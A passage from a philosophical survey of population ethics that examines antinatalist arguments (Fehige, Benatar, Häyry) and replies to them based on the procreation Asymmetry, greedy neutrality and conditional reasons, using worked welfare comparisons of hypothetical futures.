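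However, the formula doesn't depend on that comparison. It compares a world with 300 units of harm to a world with none, and the total is the same whoever caused the shortfalls, so blaming the oppressors doesn't change the ranking. Blaming them does weaken the case for a duty to prevent births, because parents who do all they can for their children aren't the ones depriving them of freedom, and the obvious remedy is to remove the regime.

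The ranking would not follow if we made a stronger claim about complaints, that a complaint about falling below 5 counts only when we compare futures in which the complainant exists. Complaints from people in Oppressed would then not count when we compare it with Empty. But unless the same hundred people exist in Free, their complaints would not count in that comparison either, and the non-identity problem would return.

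Using two standards would avoid this. A shortfall below 5 could count in any comparison between populated futures, while only a shortfall below zero would count in favour of having nobody. Free would then be better than Oppressed, and Empty would be better than Miserable but no better than Oppressed. (Because Free is better than Oppressed, Empty couldn't be equal to both, so it would have to be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either.) This seems the most promising reply, because it counts oppression as bad without making the slaves' grievances a reason to have no descendants. Its defenders still have to explain why the standard should change when one of the futures is empty.

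A theory of rights can also avoid ranking Empty above Oppressed. Many philosophers treat rights as limits on what each person may do, and deny that we may violate one person's rights to stop others from committing five violations. On this approach nobody adds up violations across whole futures, so Empty cannot rank higher for having fewer of them. Would-be parents may still have a duty not to have children. Kavka's couple must not sign the contract, and on Archard's argument nobody in Oppressed may knowingly have a child who will be a slave. But other people may not force them to remain childless, since that would violate the rights of the living. This reply doesn't help a philosopher who does add up violations. A right to freedom is a right to be free if one exists. The people in Oppressed exist, so their rights bind, while Empty contains no later people whose rights anyone could violate.

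How the later people view their own lives might also matter. Some philosophers argue that a person with a life worth living would waive any right that her creation violated, so her parents harmed her without wronging her. Harman answers with two examples: the camp prisoner, who values what he learned so much that he doesn't wish the Nazis had left him free, and a woman who loves the child she had after a rape and so doesn't wish the past undone. Both still have a complaint, so a lack of regret doesn't erase a wrong. But the examples are imperfect models of creation, because both victims already existed when they were wronged.

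If endorsement did cancel complaints and everybody endorsed their life, Oppressed would score 0 and Empty would no longer rank above it. But a single dissenter among the hundred would leave a shortfall of 3, and Empty would rank higher again. Oppressed would also tie with Free if everyone were content, so a regime could improve its ranking by teaching its subjects to accept their condition. The reply is more plausible if gladness cancels only the complaint about existing, since Kavka's slave can be glad that he exists and still want his freedom.

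Finally, a theory can combine threshold and comparative harm. Meyer and Roser favour this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with a thief who steals a rich man's new convertible. The theft clearly harms the owner, even though he stays far above any plausible threshold. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* point out that the comparative standard also fits how courts set compensation for such losses.

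The combined view adds a second way to be a victim, but the people in Oppressed still count as victims under the first, so it still ranks a quiet extinction above Oppressed. It does change the ranking of some violent extinctions. In the massacre that cuts a hundred present lives from +8 to +3, each victim has a threshold shortfall of 2. The total is 200, less than the 300 in Oppressed, so threshold harm alone ranks the massacre higher. A theory that counts the larger of each person's threshold shortfall and comparative loss raises the massacre's total to 500. The total for Oppressed stays at 300, because the people in it would not otherwise exist and so have no comparative loss. Oppressed then ranks above the massacre. But with two hundred oppressed people, the total for Oppressed rises to 600, and the massacre ranks higher again.

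## Antinatalists who accept the conclusion, from 1998 to the present

Antinatalists hold that creating new people is wrong, or makes things worse. Many of them accept that extinction ranks above a flourishing world, although Holtug thought that any theory with this ranking must contain a mistake. These antinatalists don't base the ranking on tyranny or mass misery, because they think even lives that most people would call good are reason enough to reject a populated future.

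### Satisfied desires

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He concludes that having a satisfied preference is only as good as having no preference at all, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. Suppose a pill makes someone thirsty and comes with just enough water to quench the thirst. On this view, taking the pill and drinking the water does that person no good. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's summary that what matters about preferences is that "they don't have a frustrated existence".

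Narveson had favoured making people happy over making happy people. Fehige draws a similar contrast between satisfying the desires people have and giving them new desires along with the means to satisfy them. Narveson gave no weight to the happiness of a person who might never exist, whereas Fehige gives no positive value to any satisfied desire, so the satisfied desires in a life cannot make up for the frustrated ones. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* names Handfield as another antifrustrationist.

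No world can therefore score above zero, since frustrated preferences lower the score and satisfied ones leave it unchanged. A world without preferences scores zero, so a perfect world would tie with an empty one, and every real world ranks below both. Knutsson (2024) quotes Fehige's conclusion that "nothing can be better than an empty world", along with a comparison to a barrel full of water. A person with every preference satisfied is like the full barrel, and a single frustration is like removing one glass, which leaves the barrel only slightly less full. The barrel can never become fuller than it was at the start.

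The five options show how far this goes beyond the simplest Asymmetry. Their welfare levels are net figures, so we need to split each life into good and bad units. Suppose every later life contains twelve units, so that a life at +8 has ten good and two bad, and a life at +2 has seven good and five bad. The table again omits present people's lives because they are the same in every option.

| Option | Good and bad in each later life | Simplest Asymmetry | Counting only the bad |
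|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 0 | 0 |
| Free | 10 and 2 | 0 | −200 |
| Mixed | 10 and 2 for 99 people, 2 and 10 for one | −8 | −208 |
| Oppressed | 7 and 5 | 0 | −500 |
| Miserable | 4 and 8 | −400 | −800 |

Empty now ranks above everything else, including Free. The order of the populated futures depends on how each person's welfare divides into good and bad units, and on how many people there are. If people in Free led fuller lives, with twenty good units and twelve bad ones, they would still be at +8, but Free would score −1,200 and rank below Miserable. A future with only ten later people, all at −8, scores −100, so it ranks above Free with its hundred flourishing people. This is harder to accept than a preference for the empty world, because the theory ranks a few wretched people above many happy ones. A defender can give severe frustrations extra weight, but enough mild ones will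 still outweigh a severe one unless the defender holds that no number of them can.

The pill example makes antifrustrationism look better than it is, because thirst is unpleasant and quenching it only returns the drinker to the starting point. But someone who acquires a love of music and then hears plenty of it seems to have gained something. Antifrustrationists could answer that the music satisfies an older wish for enjoyment, but they would then need to find an older wish behind every new pleasure.

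### Benatar's four cells

The best-known antinatalist, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm. His main argument compares two scenarios for a possible person.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

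The two cells on the left are uncontroversial. On the right, Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it. Sullivan-Bissett explains in *Better to Return Whence We Came* that, on Benatar's view, the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody, and someone who never exists cannot be deprived of anything.

Benatar then compares the columns one row at a time. In the pain row, never existing is better. In the pleasure row, he argues that existing is no better than never existing, even though something good seems preferable to something merely not bad. He supports this with an analogy between two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and lacks the capacity for quick recovery. That capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Benatar thinks pleasure is likewise good for people who exist but gives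 them no advantage over never existing. Never existing is therefore better in one row and worse in neither, which is the pattern of Vetter's dominance argument. Benatar concludes that existence is always a net harm, even if the life is pure bliss apart from one pinprick.

The pleasure row is the weakest part of the argument. Take a life with ten units of pleasure and two of pain. If we score the absence of the pain as +2 and the absence of the pleasure as zero, existence scores 8 and never existing scores 2. Benatar needs the ten units of pleasure to give existence no advantage. His analogy to quick recovery from illness doesn't establish this, because quick recovery is useful only to someone who gets ill, while most people value friendship or music for its own sake. Draper, in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts Benatar's asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better, and Mogensen also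 disputes the inference.

Benatar's argument also raises the question of who benefits when pain is absent. He claims that existence is bad for those who exist, and that "better never to have been" is a loose way of saying this, not a claim that people who never exist are literally better off. But critics can ask why, if the absence of pain can be good with nobody to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure cannot be bad with nobody to miss it. Benatar's best answer is that his asymmetry explains judgments people already make. For example, they feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. This gives his asymmetry some support, though the ordinary Asymmetry explains the same reaction without implying that every life is a harm.

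Among the five options, Benatar ranks Empty above Free, so his preference for Empty does not depend on oppression. Oppression can affect how much worse a populated future is than Empty, but even the best government could not make it better than Empty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Benatar has also offered a "misanthropic" argument. Arguments of that kind are based on the harm people do to others, so they could count somewhat more heavily against a tyranny, because it would contain oppressors as well as their victims.

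### How good ordinary lives are

In *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, an interview in Farsight magazine, Benatar makes a second argument, independent of the asymmetry, that every life contains more pain than pleasure and that people fail to notice. They remember good things more readily than bad ones, judge their lives against other people's, and adapt to misfortune, so that someone who loses the use of their legs later reports being nearly as content as before. He adds that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure, and that most people would refuse to endure an hour of the worst possible pain in exchange for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure.

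If Benatar is right about this, Free could never exist, because nobody would really be at +8. Every populated future would resemble Miserable, so the total view would also rank Empty first. The quality argument could therefore lead nearly every theory of population to that ranking, but only if lives are as bad as Benatar believes.

The evidence doesn't show that ordinary lives aren't worth living, because a person can exaggerate how good life is and still have a life worth living. Benatar mentions that most people rate their quality of life above average, but this shows at most that they misjudge their place relative to others. An injured person who adapts may be mistaken about their welfare, or may have recovered much of it. The refusal of the 23-hour bargain shows that extreme pain is very bad, but not how common it is in ordinary lives.

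Benatar says that contentment isn't enough, giving the example of a genetically engineered slave who suffers great hardship but is happy to be a slave. Breeding such slaves seems plainly wrong, but that doesn't show that ordinary people resemble them. Someone can distrust contentment that a master has engineered and still trust a free person's report of enjoying life.

The interviewer asks whether a future implant that removed pain would change the conclusion. Benatar answers that people had children for hundreds of thousands of years before anaesthesia, and that a promise of future relief would not have justified all those births. This is a fair objection to births before the implant arrives, but it doesn't apply to later ones. If a life contained nothing bad at all, the asymmetry would give no reason against creating it.

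### Dying out without killing

Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. Killing people would cut their lives short, and in the interview he says that people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live. He also rejects forcing anyone to remain childless. He wants humanity to phase itself out voluntarily, but he doesn't expect this to happen.

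Leak's *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (2026) examines whether Benatar is entitled to treat death this way. Benatar says death is bad both because it deprives people of the good things in life and because it annihilates them. The first explanation fits awkwardly with his second argument, because if the rest of someone's life will contain more bad than good, death deprives them of a future that is bad on balance. Benatar therefore has to rely largely on annihilation being bad enough to outweigh the suffering that death would prevent. The distinction would matter a great deal to an agent able to act on the ranking, such as the antinatalist AI that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined.

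Extinction would also harm people, since the last generation would grow old without help. *Better Never to Have Been* allows that creating some new people might be justified if it spared the final people much greater suffering. In such a phased extinction, each generation would be smaller than the one before.

Phasing out humanity over several generations could cause less harm than ending reproduction at once. As a rough illustration, suppose a hundred people would each suffer ten units of harm from having no successors, or 1,000 units in total, and each new life involves two units of harm. If later generations number 50, 20 and then 5, and only the final five people suffer from having no successors, the 75 new lives add 150 units and the lack of successors adds 50, for a total of 200. If each generation instead replaces itself in full, every new generation adds 200 units and the 1,000 is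 only postponed.

This probably reconciles the book with the interview, in which Benatar rejects the misery of the final people as an argument for procreation. Farsight quotes him comparing that argument to a Ponzi scheme, which must keep producing new sufferers to spare the existing ones. The comparison fits a population that keeps replacing itself, but not one that shrinks towards zero.

Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018), a hostile commentary, objects that Benatar's discussion of phased extinction treats the final people as a single group, although people have very unequal access to the essentials of life. Rich countries could perhaps pay for machines and imported carers while poor ones went without. This is a serious objection to any actual plan, but it has less force against the ranking, because an antinatalist can count the extra suffering and still find it smaller than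 the suffering of all later generations.

### Parfit's two missing premises

Benatar's arguments ask readers to believe either that nearly everyone misjudges their own life or that pleasure gives existence no advantage. Häyry offers a route that requires neither. He argues that Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* was one factual and one normative premise short of antinatalism, and he combines those premises with claims he finds in Parfit:

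1. It is wrong to harm people unless something justifies the harm.
2. Causing someone to exist with a life not worth living harms that person, even if it happens in the distant future.
3. **The factual premise:** every family line will eventually produce at least one person whose life is not worth living.
4. So having children is wrong unless something justifies that harm.
5. The only possible justification is that the benefits to many others outweigh it.
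6. **The normative premise:** people should not routinely condone sacrificing one person or a few to benefit the many.
7. So having children is wrong.

Under Premise 2, people are a cause of events long after their deaths, so Häyry limits blame to harms they can foresee. In one example, a woman buys olive oil and carefully recycles the bottle, but a century later someone steps on its splinters in a forest, which she could not have foreseen. Häyry thinks parents can foresee that some descendant will have a terrible life, even if they give their own children every advantage.

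Some arithmetic supports this. Benatar calculates that if every couple has three children, an original couple has 88,572 descendants over ten generations. If each descendant has an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of a life not worth living, the chance that at least one has such a life is 59 per cent. Two more generations raise the number of descendants to 797,160 and the chance to 99.97 per cent. But the factual premise concerns every family line, and many lines end early because a couple's only child has no children. Parents could also hope that medicine will reduce the risk, though Häyry doubts that lives not worth living will ever disappear.

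The normative premise is more doubtful. The usual objections to sacrificing the few concern victims who could have been left alone, such as an innocent man whom the authorities frame to prevent a riot. The miserable descendant has no such alternative, and nobody uses that person's misery to make the others happy. Still, the misery is real and the happy relatives do nothing to relieve it, so a parent who appeals to their happiness accepts that other people's good lives can justify the misery. Häyry presents the argument as an exploration, not a defence of antinatalism, and grants that Parfit might have rejected either of its last two premises.

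Like Sikora's argument about the miserable few, this argument counts against creating Mixed, but not against Free or Oppressed as described, because everyone there has a life worth living. To object to those two, Häyry would have to argue that no real future would keep every life worth living.

In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) set aside three arguments for antinatalism. They find the argument from poor quality of life unconvincing, the one from asymmetry incomprehensible, and the one from lack of consent (the subject of Shiffrin's gold cubes) complicated. They argue instead that reproduction gives life meaning only because adults teach children to value it before they can make up their own minds, and that parents morally corrupt themselves by doing this. They also defend voluntary extinction. They think views that condemn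 only some births, or condemn births only for a time, are better called "selective pronatalism".

The argument depends on the manipulation, so it would not apply to parents who raised their children to decide freely whether to have children themselves. Such parents may be rare, but because they are possible, the argument is a weaker basis for condemning all reproduction than Benatar's asymmetry would be if it were sound.

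### Where defenders of the Asymmetry part company

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit contrasts pessimists with optimists who hold person-affecting views. Both deny that voluntary extinction would be bad. The pessimists think life is bad, while the optimists think it is usually good but don't think that adding more good lives makes things better. Ordinary defenders of the Asymmetry are optimists of this kind, and they hold that people may create a happy person but need not.

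The difference lies in how the two groups handle the good and bad within one life. Write g for the good in a life and b for the bad:

Simplest Asymmetry: the life counts for min(0, g − b)

Counting only the bad: the life counts for −b

For someone with ten units of good and two of bad, the first formula gives zero and the second gives −2. Ordinary defenders let the good in a life make up for the bad in that life, since the same person has both, but not for the bad in anyone else's life. Antinatalists who follow Fehige or Benatar don't allow compensation even within a life when the question is whether to create the person, because a person who never existed would have had nothing bad to compensate for.

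The ordinary view is closer to how people judge their own lives. Most people think their lives were worth the illnesses and disappointments, and it would be strange to tell them that these hardships count against their existence while everything they enjoyed counts for nothing. Benatar can reply that people who already exist have an interest in enjoying things. This explains why pleasure matters to them now, but it does not show that a life with far more good than bad was a misfortune.

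Ordinary defenders often treat an antinatalist implication as evidence against a theory. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Johann Frick, who says such an implication would be a "serious strike" against an idea because most people find antinatalism implausible. Knutsson, who holds that the best possible population size is zero, replies that what seems implausible to most people is close to no argument at all. He is right that popular judgments can be wrong, but Benatar's argument also depends on them, including the one about the uninhabited island. An antinatalist who relies on those judgments needs a reason to dismiss the equally common one that creating happy people is permissible.

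On the simplest Asymmetry, a couple who have a child at +8 make nothing worse, but Empty still ranks above Mixed. A philosopher who accepts this view can therefore disagree with Benatar about almost every individual birth and still agree with him that extinction would be better.

### Forbidding births and ranking worlds

The word "antinatalism" covers both a prohibition and a ranking. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses it for the ranking, which places an outcome where humans go extinct above one where they survive for a very long time, even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. She adds that if choices are closely connected to the value of their outcomes, then choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong. She accepts that connection only "for the moment", and without it neither the ranking nor the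 prohibition implies the other.

Someone can rank Empty first and still think it is permissible to have children. Parents might have a right to found a family, or morality might let them give special weight to a project central to their lives. On this view, each birth makes the world slightly worse but is still permissible, like many other acts that make the world slightly worse.

Someone can also think procreation is wrong and still deny that extinction would be better. In *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance*, Lo Sapio (2024) finds problems in the asymmetry argument but sees strength in the arguments from consent and from the imposition of life. He proposes an antinatalism that accepts procreation in narrowly defined circumstances to avert human extinction, which he thinks could be catastrophic from a cosmic perspective. Even someone who thinks procreation is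 always wrong, because a child can't consent to being created, can regard human extinction as a tragedy that people have no permissible way to prevent.

The two positions differ when one birth would prevent others. Suppose that one couple's having a child would lead a thousand other couples to have none. This is an improvement on Benatar's ranking because far fewer people are harmed, but a strict prohibition still forbids the couple to have the child. Phased extinction also involves creating some people to reduce total suffering, so its supporters need a prohibition that allows exceptions when a birth would prevent enough harm.

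The positions also differ over accidental extinction. Suppose an otherwise harmless chemical leak made everyone infertile and, as in the five options, present people stayed at +8. Anyone who ranks Empty above Free must welcome the leak. An antinatalist who only forbids procreation can regret it because it ended humanity, even though nobody did anything wrong.

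## 2005 to 2021: whether neutral lives can offset bad ones

Holtug's argument for extinction and Benatar's argument against being born both rely on the Decomposition Principle, under which a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall. Broome (2005) showed in *Should We Value Population?* that this principle, though it looks like simple arithmetic, conflicts with the belief that adding happy people is neutral.

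Broome, an Oxford philosopher, begins with road safety. Safer roads save people who go on to have descendants, and the descendants' total welfare far exceeds that of the people saved. Yet Broome knew of no economist who had counted it when valuing a safety measure. He calls this attitude the intuition of neutrality. In his version, neutrality applies to a wide range of welfare levels. The range excludes lives full of suffering and may or may not have an upper limit.

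### Neutral does not mean equal

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good", except perhaps at one level of welfare. Suppose one person exists at a welfare level of 5, and we could add a second person at either 5 or 6. If each addition left the world just as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good. But they contain the same two people, and the world with the second person at 6 is better, because it is better for that person and no worse for the other.

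The simplest Asymmetry makes this mistake, which is why it ranked Free level with Oppressed.

Broome's repair is to treat the worlds with and without the extra person as incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The standard illustration is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother in France and leaving to fight with the Free French. The options served such different values that neither seems better, and a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other. On this reading, adding a person at wellbeing level 5 and adding a person at level 6 can both be neutral, even though the second is better than the first.

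### How a neutral life cancels a loss

The repair has a surprising consequence. Mogensen presents it with the following numbers, to which the names are added here for convenience.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

Equal is better than Unequal because the same two people exist in both, and in Equal they have more total welfare and share it evenly. Neutrality implies that Unequal is not worse than Alone, because Unequal only adds someone whose life is worth living. If Alone were better than Equal, it would also be better than Unequal, which would contradict neutrality. So Alone is not better than Equal.

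Yet Equal differs from Alone in only two ways. The first person has lost a unit of welfare, which is bad, and a second person exists, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral change has cancelled the bad one. In Broome's version, the loss is that a man dies at sixty instead of eighty. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can "swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

Hardly anyone will deny that Equal is better than Unequal, so we have to give up either neutrality or the Decomposition Principle. Broome gives up neutrality. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the intuition survives if we interpret it correctly. Many who hold the Asymmetry would rather give up the Decomposition Principle.

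### The last generation again

Mogensen's main point is that if defenders of the Asymmetry have to reject the Decomposition Principle anyway, Holtug can't use it to work out what their view implies. He also argues directly, adapting unpublished work by Tomi Francis, that the Asymmetry allows a mixture of good and bad lives to be no worse than nobody existing.

His example has one existing person at 5 and two possible newcomers. Adding both newcomers at 1 is neutral. Adding one at −1 and the other at 5 is better than adding both at 1, because one gains four units while the other loses two. So adding one at −1 and the other at 5 is not worse than adding neither.

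The same argument works for Mixed, the future with 99 later people at +8 and one at −8. We need a middle outcome, Drab, in which a hundred later people all live at +1. Present people are at +8 in every outcome.

1. Empty is not better than Drab, because Drab only adds lives worth living.
2. Mixed is better than Drab. In moving from Drab to Mixed, 99 people gain seven units each, or 693 in total, and one person loses nine.
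3. If Empty were better than Mixed, it would also be better than Drab, contrary to line 1.
4. So Empty is not better than Mixed.

Drab doesn't have to be a future that anyone could bring about, because it only serves to connect the other two. We can therefore stipulate that its hundred people are the same individuals as those in Mixed, which avoids the non-identity problem. The argument also works with larger populations. In the future of ten billion people where one in 100,000 is miserable, the happy majority gain about 70 billion units over a drab future of the same size, and the miserable lose 900,000.

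A committed victim-based theorist will object to line 2. Someone who thinks good lives can't make up for someone else's bad life will rank Drab above Mixed, and can then consistently rank Empty above Mixed as well. Choosing another middle outcome won't avoid this objection, because everyone in it must have a life worth living, so the person at −8 always has to fall from above zero for the benefit of others.

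Mogensen doesn't need to convince this theorist. He wants to show that the Asymmetry alone doesn't favour extinction, and this requires only that line 2 be consistent with the Asymmetry. Anyone who still ranks Empty above Mixed is relying on a further belief about trade-offs between people. That belief has an unwelcome implication even where extinction is not in question: a world in which everyone's life is barely good is better than a world with one miserable inhabitant, however many others flourish.

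### Davina's two periods

Mogensen uses the same reasoning against Benatar, replacing the people in the example with periods in one possible life. Davina might never exist, or she might exist and have a blissful first period at 5 and a second period of mild suffering at −1. By the reasoning in Benatar's table, the suffering makes existing worse for her overall, and the bliss does not offset it.

The middle step is a life with a mild pleasure of 1 in each period and no suffering. Benatar says such a life would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and so no worse for Davina than never existing. But the life at 5 and then −1 seems better for her than the life at 1 and 1, since she gains four units in the first period and loses two in the second. If never existing were better than the life with some suffering, it would also have to be better than the painless life, which Benatar denies.

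Benatar could say that no amount of pleasure makes up for pain, even within a life. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Benatar would then have to deny that going through pain now for greater happiness later can ever be better for someone. This would be hard to reconcile with Benatar's own table, which counts pleasure as good for anyone who exists. Davina exists in both of the lives we are comparing, so by Benatar's standards the bliss missing from the milder life is a deprivation.

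Benatar faces a second difficulty because he says we should be *indifferent* between the painless life and never existing. If that means the two are equally good, then the better life, with its period of suffering, would be better for Davina than never existing, and coming into existence would have benefited her. To avoid this, he has to treat the painless life and never existing as incommensurate, as Broome did with worlds, which makes the neutrality greedy.

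Mogensen's reply applies only to antinatalists who give pleasure some positive value once a person exists. It does not apply to Fehige, because he gives satisfied desires no positive value even within a life.

### Goods that depend on a condition

Mogensen shows that defenders of the Asymmetry have to reject the Decomposition Principle, but doesn't explain why a bad thing and a neutral thing should fail to add up. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2019) offers an explanation based on conditional desires. Someone may want to scratch their nose on the condition that it itches. If it itches, the desire is satisfied when they scratch it and frustrated when they can't reach it. If it never itches, the desire is cancelled. A sensible person prefers either satisfaction or cancellation to frustration, but need not prefer a scratched itch to no itch.

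Nebel suggests that everything good for a person is conditional in this way on that person existing. A happy life satisfies the conditions, a miserable one frustrates them, and never existing cancels them. A miserable life is therefore worse for someone than never existing, while a happy life and never existing are incommensurate. Fehige instead treats a fully satisfied life and no life as exactly equal.

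Nebel supports the idea with judgments about early death. Suppose an asteroid may kill both Addie, who is twenty, and Ziggy, who has only just been conceived. If both would otherwise live happily to eighty, many people think death is worse for Addie, though Ziggy would lose twenty more years. If both would otherwise be miserable until eighty, death seems a greater mercy for Ziggy. Nebel explains the difference by saying that most important goods are conditional on capacities and desires that Addie has and Ziggy lacks. He admits that the judgment about Ziggy is controversial. He presents his theory as an account of how the Asymmetry could be true, and a convinced utilitarian has no particular reason to accept it.

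Nebel's answer to the antinatalist is more generally useful. It concerns the rule behind Holtug's inference, that an outcome is better if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Nebel gives an abstract pattern in which this rule ranks outcomes in a cycle. We can illustrate it with three people.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | never exists |
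| B | 6 | never exists | 5 |
| C | never exists | 5 | 6 |

B is better than A for the first person and, on Nebel's view, worse for nobody, because a happy life and never existing are incommensurate for the other two. So the rule ranks B above A. It likewise ranks C above B because of the third person, and A above C because of the second. Each outcome would then be worse than another in the set, and all three contain one person at 5 and one at 6. The rule must therefore be wrong if incommensurate options are allowed. A sound version would require the better outcome to be *at least as good* in every other respect, which is stronger than requiring it to be no worse.

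This also answers Vetter, whose dominance argument assumed that having a happy child and having none are morally equal. If the two are incommensurate, not having the child no longer dominates. Nebel applies the point to a third case, a life certain to be good overall but with some bad in it. He doesn't offer a complete theory of what to conclude instead, though he mentions Rabinowicz's as a candidate.

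### Frick's standards for people who exist

Frick coined the name "Decomposition Principle" in a 2017 paper on the survival of humanity. He rejects the principle because he thinks our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), he blames earlier failures to explain the Asymmetry on the assumption that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always better.

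Like Narveson in 1967, Frick compares creating people to making promises. We can comply with the duty to keep promises by making none, but we violate it if we make one we are certain to break. If we likewise have reason to ensure that anyone who exists has a good life, we comply with that reason as fully by creating nobody as by creating a happy person.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, adds a condition that people exist, without specifying which people, and argues that this also handles the non-identity problem. If somebody will exist either way, we have reason to prefer that the happier person exist, even though choosing the other would make nobody worse off.

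On this account, a happy life is a case of someone existing and having what they should have, and this doesn't require us to add up the lives in Mixed as 99 zeros and one −8. But the promise analogy doesn't tell us how to weigh 99 successes against one failure. A person who keeps 99 promises and knowingly breaks the hundredth still had a reason not to make that last one. Likewise, if we can foresee that somebody in Mixed will be miserable, the analogy seems to give us a reason against creating the group, and Frick needs something more to explain why the happy lives can defeat that reason.

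Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies fail to match the Asymmetry, and that acting for people's sake is compatible with having a reason to create happy people. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) examine the principle and the two inference rules that Frick uses to derive both halves of the Asymmetry, and find his account more plausible than earlier ones.

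Frick later changed his mind about Broome's example and, as Mogensen reports, now lets the ranking of outcomes depend on which options are available. If only Alone and Equal are available, Alone is better, because everyone in it has 5 and everyone in Equal has 4. When all three are available, Unequal becomes worse than Alone, because choosing Unequal would be unjust to a second person who could have had 4.

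This would weaken the argument about Mixed. Drab is usually not an option, and if rankings depend on which options are available, we can't use comparisons with Drab to rank Empty against Mixed. Mogensen answers that outcomes can also arise without anyone choosing them. It is hard to see why Equal should be no worse than Alone when nobody chooses between them, but worse when someone does.

### Bader's shortened lives

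Bader derives the reason against creating miserable people from a consistency requirement that we should not start something if we ought to stop all its effects from unfolding.

His model describes a life that keeps getting worse. Someone who could end this life at any moment, and was committed to doing so whenever a shorter life would be better, would have ended it before any time it might reach. So the life could not exist for any length of time, and someone with that commitment can't consistently create it.

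A happy life produces no such contradiction. Continuing it is better than cutting it short, but a commitment to continuing it is compatible with creating it and gives no reason for or against creating it.

For groups, he shortens everyone's life together and asks whether the group fares better overall. If a couple could have twins, one highly miserable and the other only moderately happy, shorter lives would be better overall, so the couple has reason not to have them. In Mixed, if welfare builds up evenly, halving all the later lives reduces their total from 784 to 392, so shortening makes things worse and there is no reason against creating the group. In Miserable, halving the lives raises the total from −400 to −200, halving them again raises it to −100, and further shortening keeps raising it until nobody exists.

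Bader's method also avoids Vetter's conclusion, because it lets us weigh a small chance of misery against a large chance of happiness before we ask whether shortening would help. Uncertainty about the number of people is harder to handle because Bader can't compare the value of populations of different sizes. He instead compares how much each population would gain or lose from being cut short. Any real decision about humanity's survival would depend on this comparison.

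The account also assumes that every good and bad in a life shrinks as the life gets shorter. This is plausible for pain but less clearly true of being born a slave, if the wrong lies in a status that a person has in full from the first day. Like line 2 of the argument about Mixed, Bader's treatment of groups lets one person's happiness make up for another's misery.

### How much protection the reply gives

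Suppose we rank populations of the same size by their total welfare. Under greedy neutrality, extinction is then not better than a future whose total welfare exceeds that of at least one equally large population whose lives are all worth living. Since a life worth living can have welfare barely above zero, any future with positive total welfare meets this condition.

This allows a lot of misery. If a hundred later people were each at +8 or −8, as many as 49 could be miserable and Empty would still not be better, because their welfare would total 16. A hundred people at +0.1 would have a total of only 10, so they can serve as the middle step. Many people who reject Holtug's conclusion about one miserable life in 100,000 will also balk at accepting 49 in a hundred. They can give misery extra weight. If each unit below zero counted ten times, the limit would fall from 49 miserable people to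 nine, and the argument about Mixed would still succeed.

Everyone in Miserable is at −4, and any population of a hundred good lives would be better for every one of them, so no middle step exists and the Asymmetry still ranks Empty above Miserable. A defender who wants to avoid extinction in every case would need a different theory, but few would want that here, since the total view also ranks Empty above Miserable.

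If all lives above zero are neutral, the argument needs no middle step for Oppressed, because its hundred people at +2 are a neutral addition. The result changes if we combine greedy neutrality with a threshold, so that only lives above 5 are neutral and anything lower counts as bad. Extinction is still not better than Mixed, whose total of 784 exceeds the 510 of a hundred people at +5.1. But Oppressed has a total of 200, which is less than that of any hundred people with lives above 5. Someone who thinks that creating people below a decent standard makes things worse can therefore accept everything in Mogensen's argument and still prefer extinction to an enduring tyranny.

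Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that extinction is not better than survival, not that survival is better. Adding a further value that survival would serve, such as Frick's value of humanity itself, may not settle the comparison, because greedy neutrality cancels good things as readily as bad ones. Mogensen compares a world with one person at wellbeing level 5 to a world with two people at 6 and 1. The larger world should be better, since the first person gains and the second is a neutral addition. But two people at 5 each would be better than two at 6 and 1, and by neutrality they are not better than one person at 5. So the world with 6 and 1 isn't better than the world with one person at 5 either.

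The same can happen to the benefits present people get from having successors. Suppose survival raised a hundred present people from +8 to +9 and was followed by a hundred later people at +8. A future with the present people at +8 and the later people at +10 has a higher total, but under neutrality it is not better than Empty. So the first future is not better than Empty either, even though everyone alive today prefers it and nobody in it has a bad life.

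### Broome's case for keeping the principle

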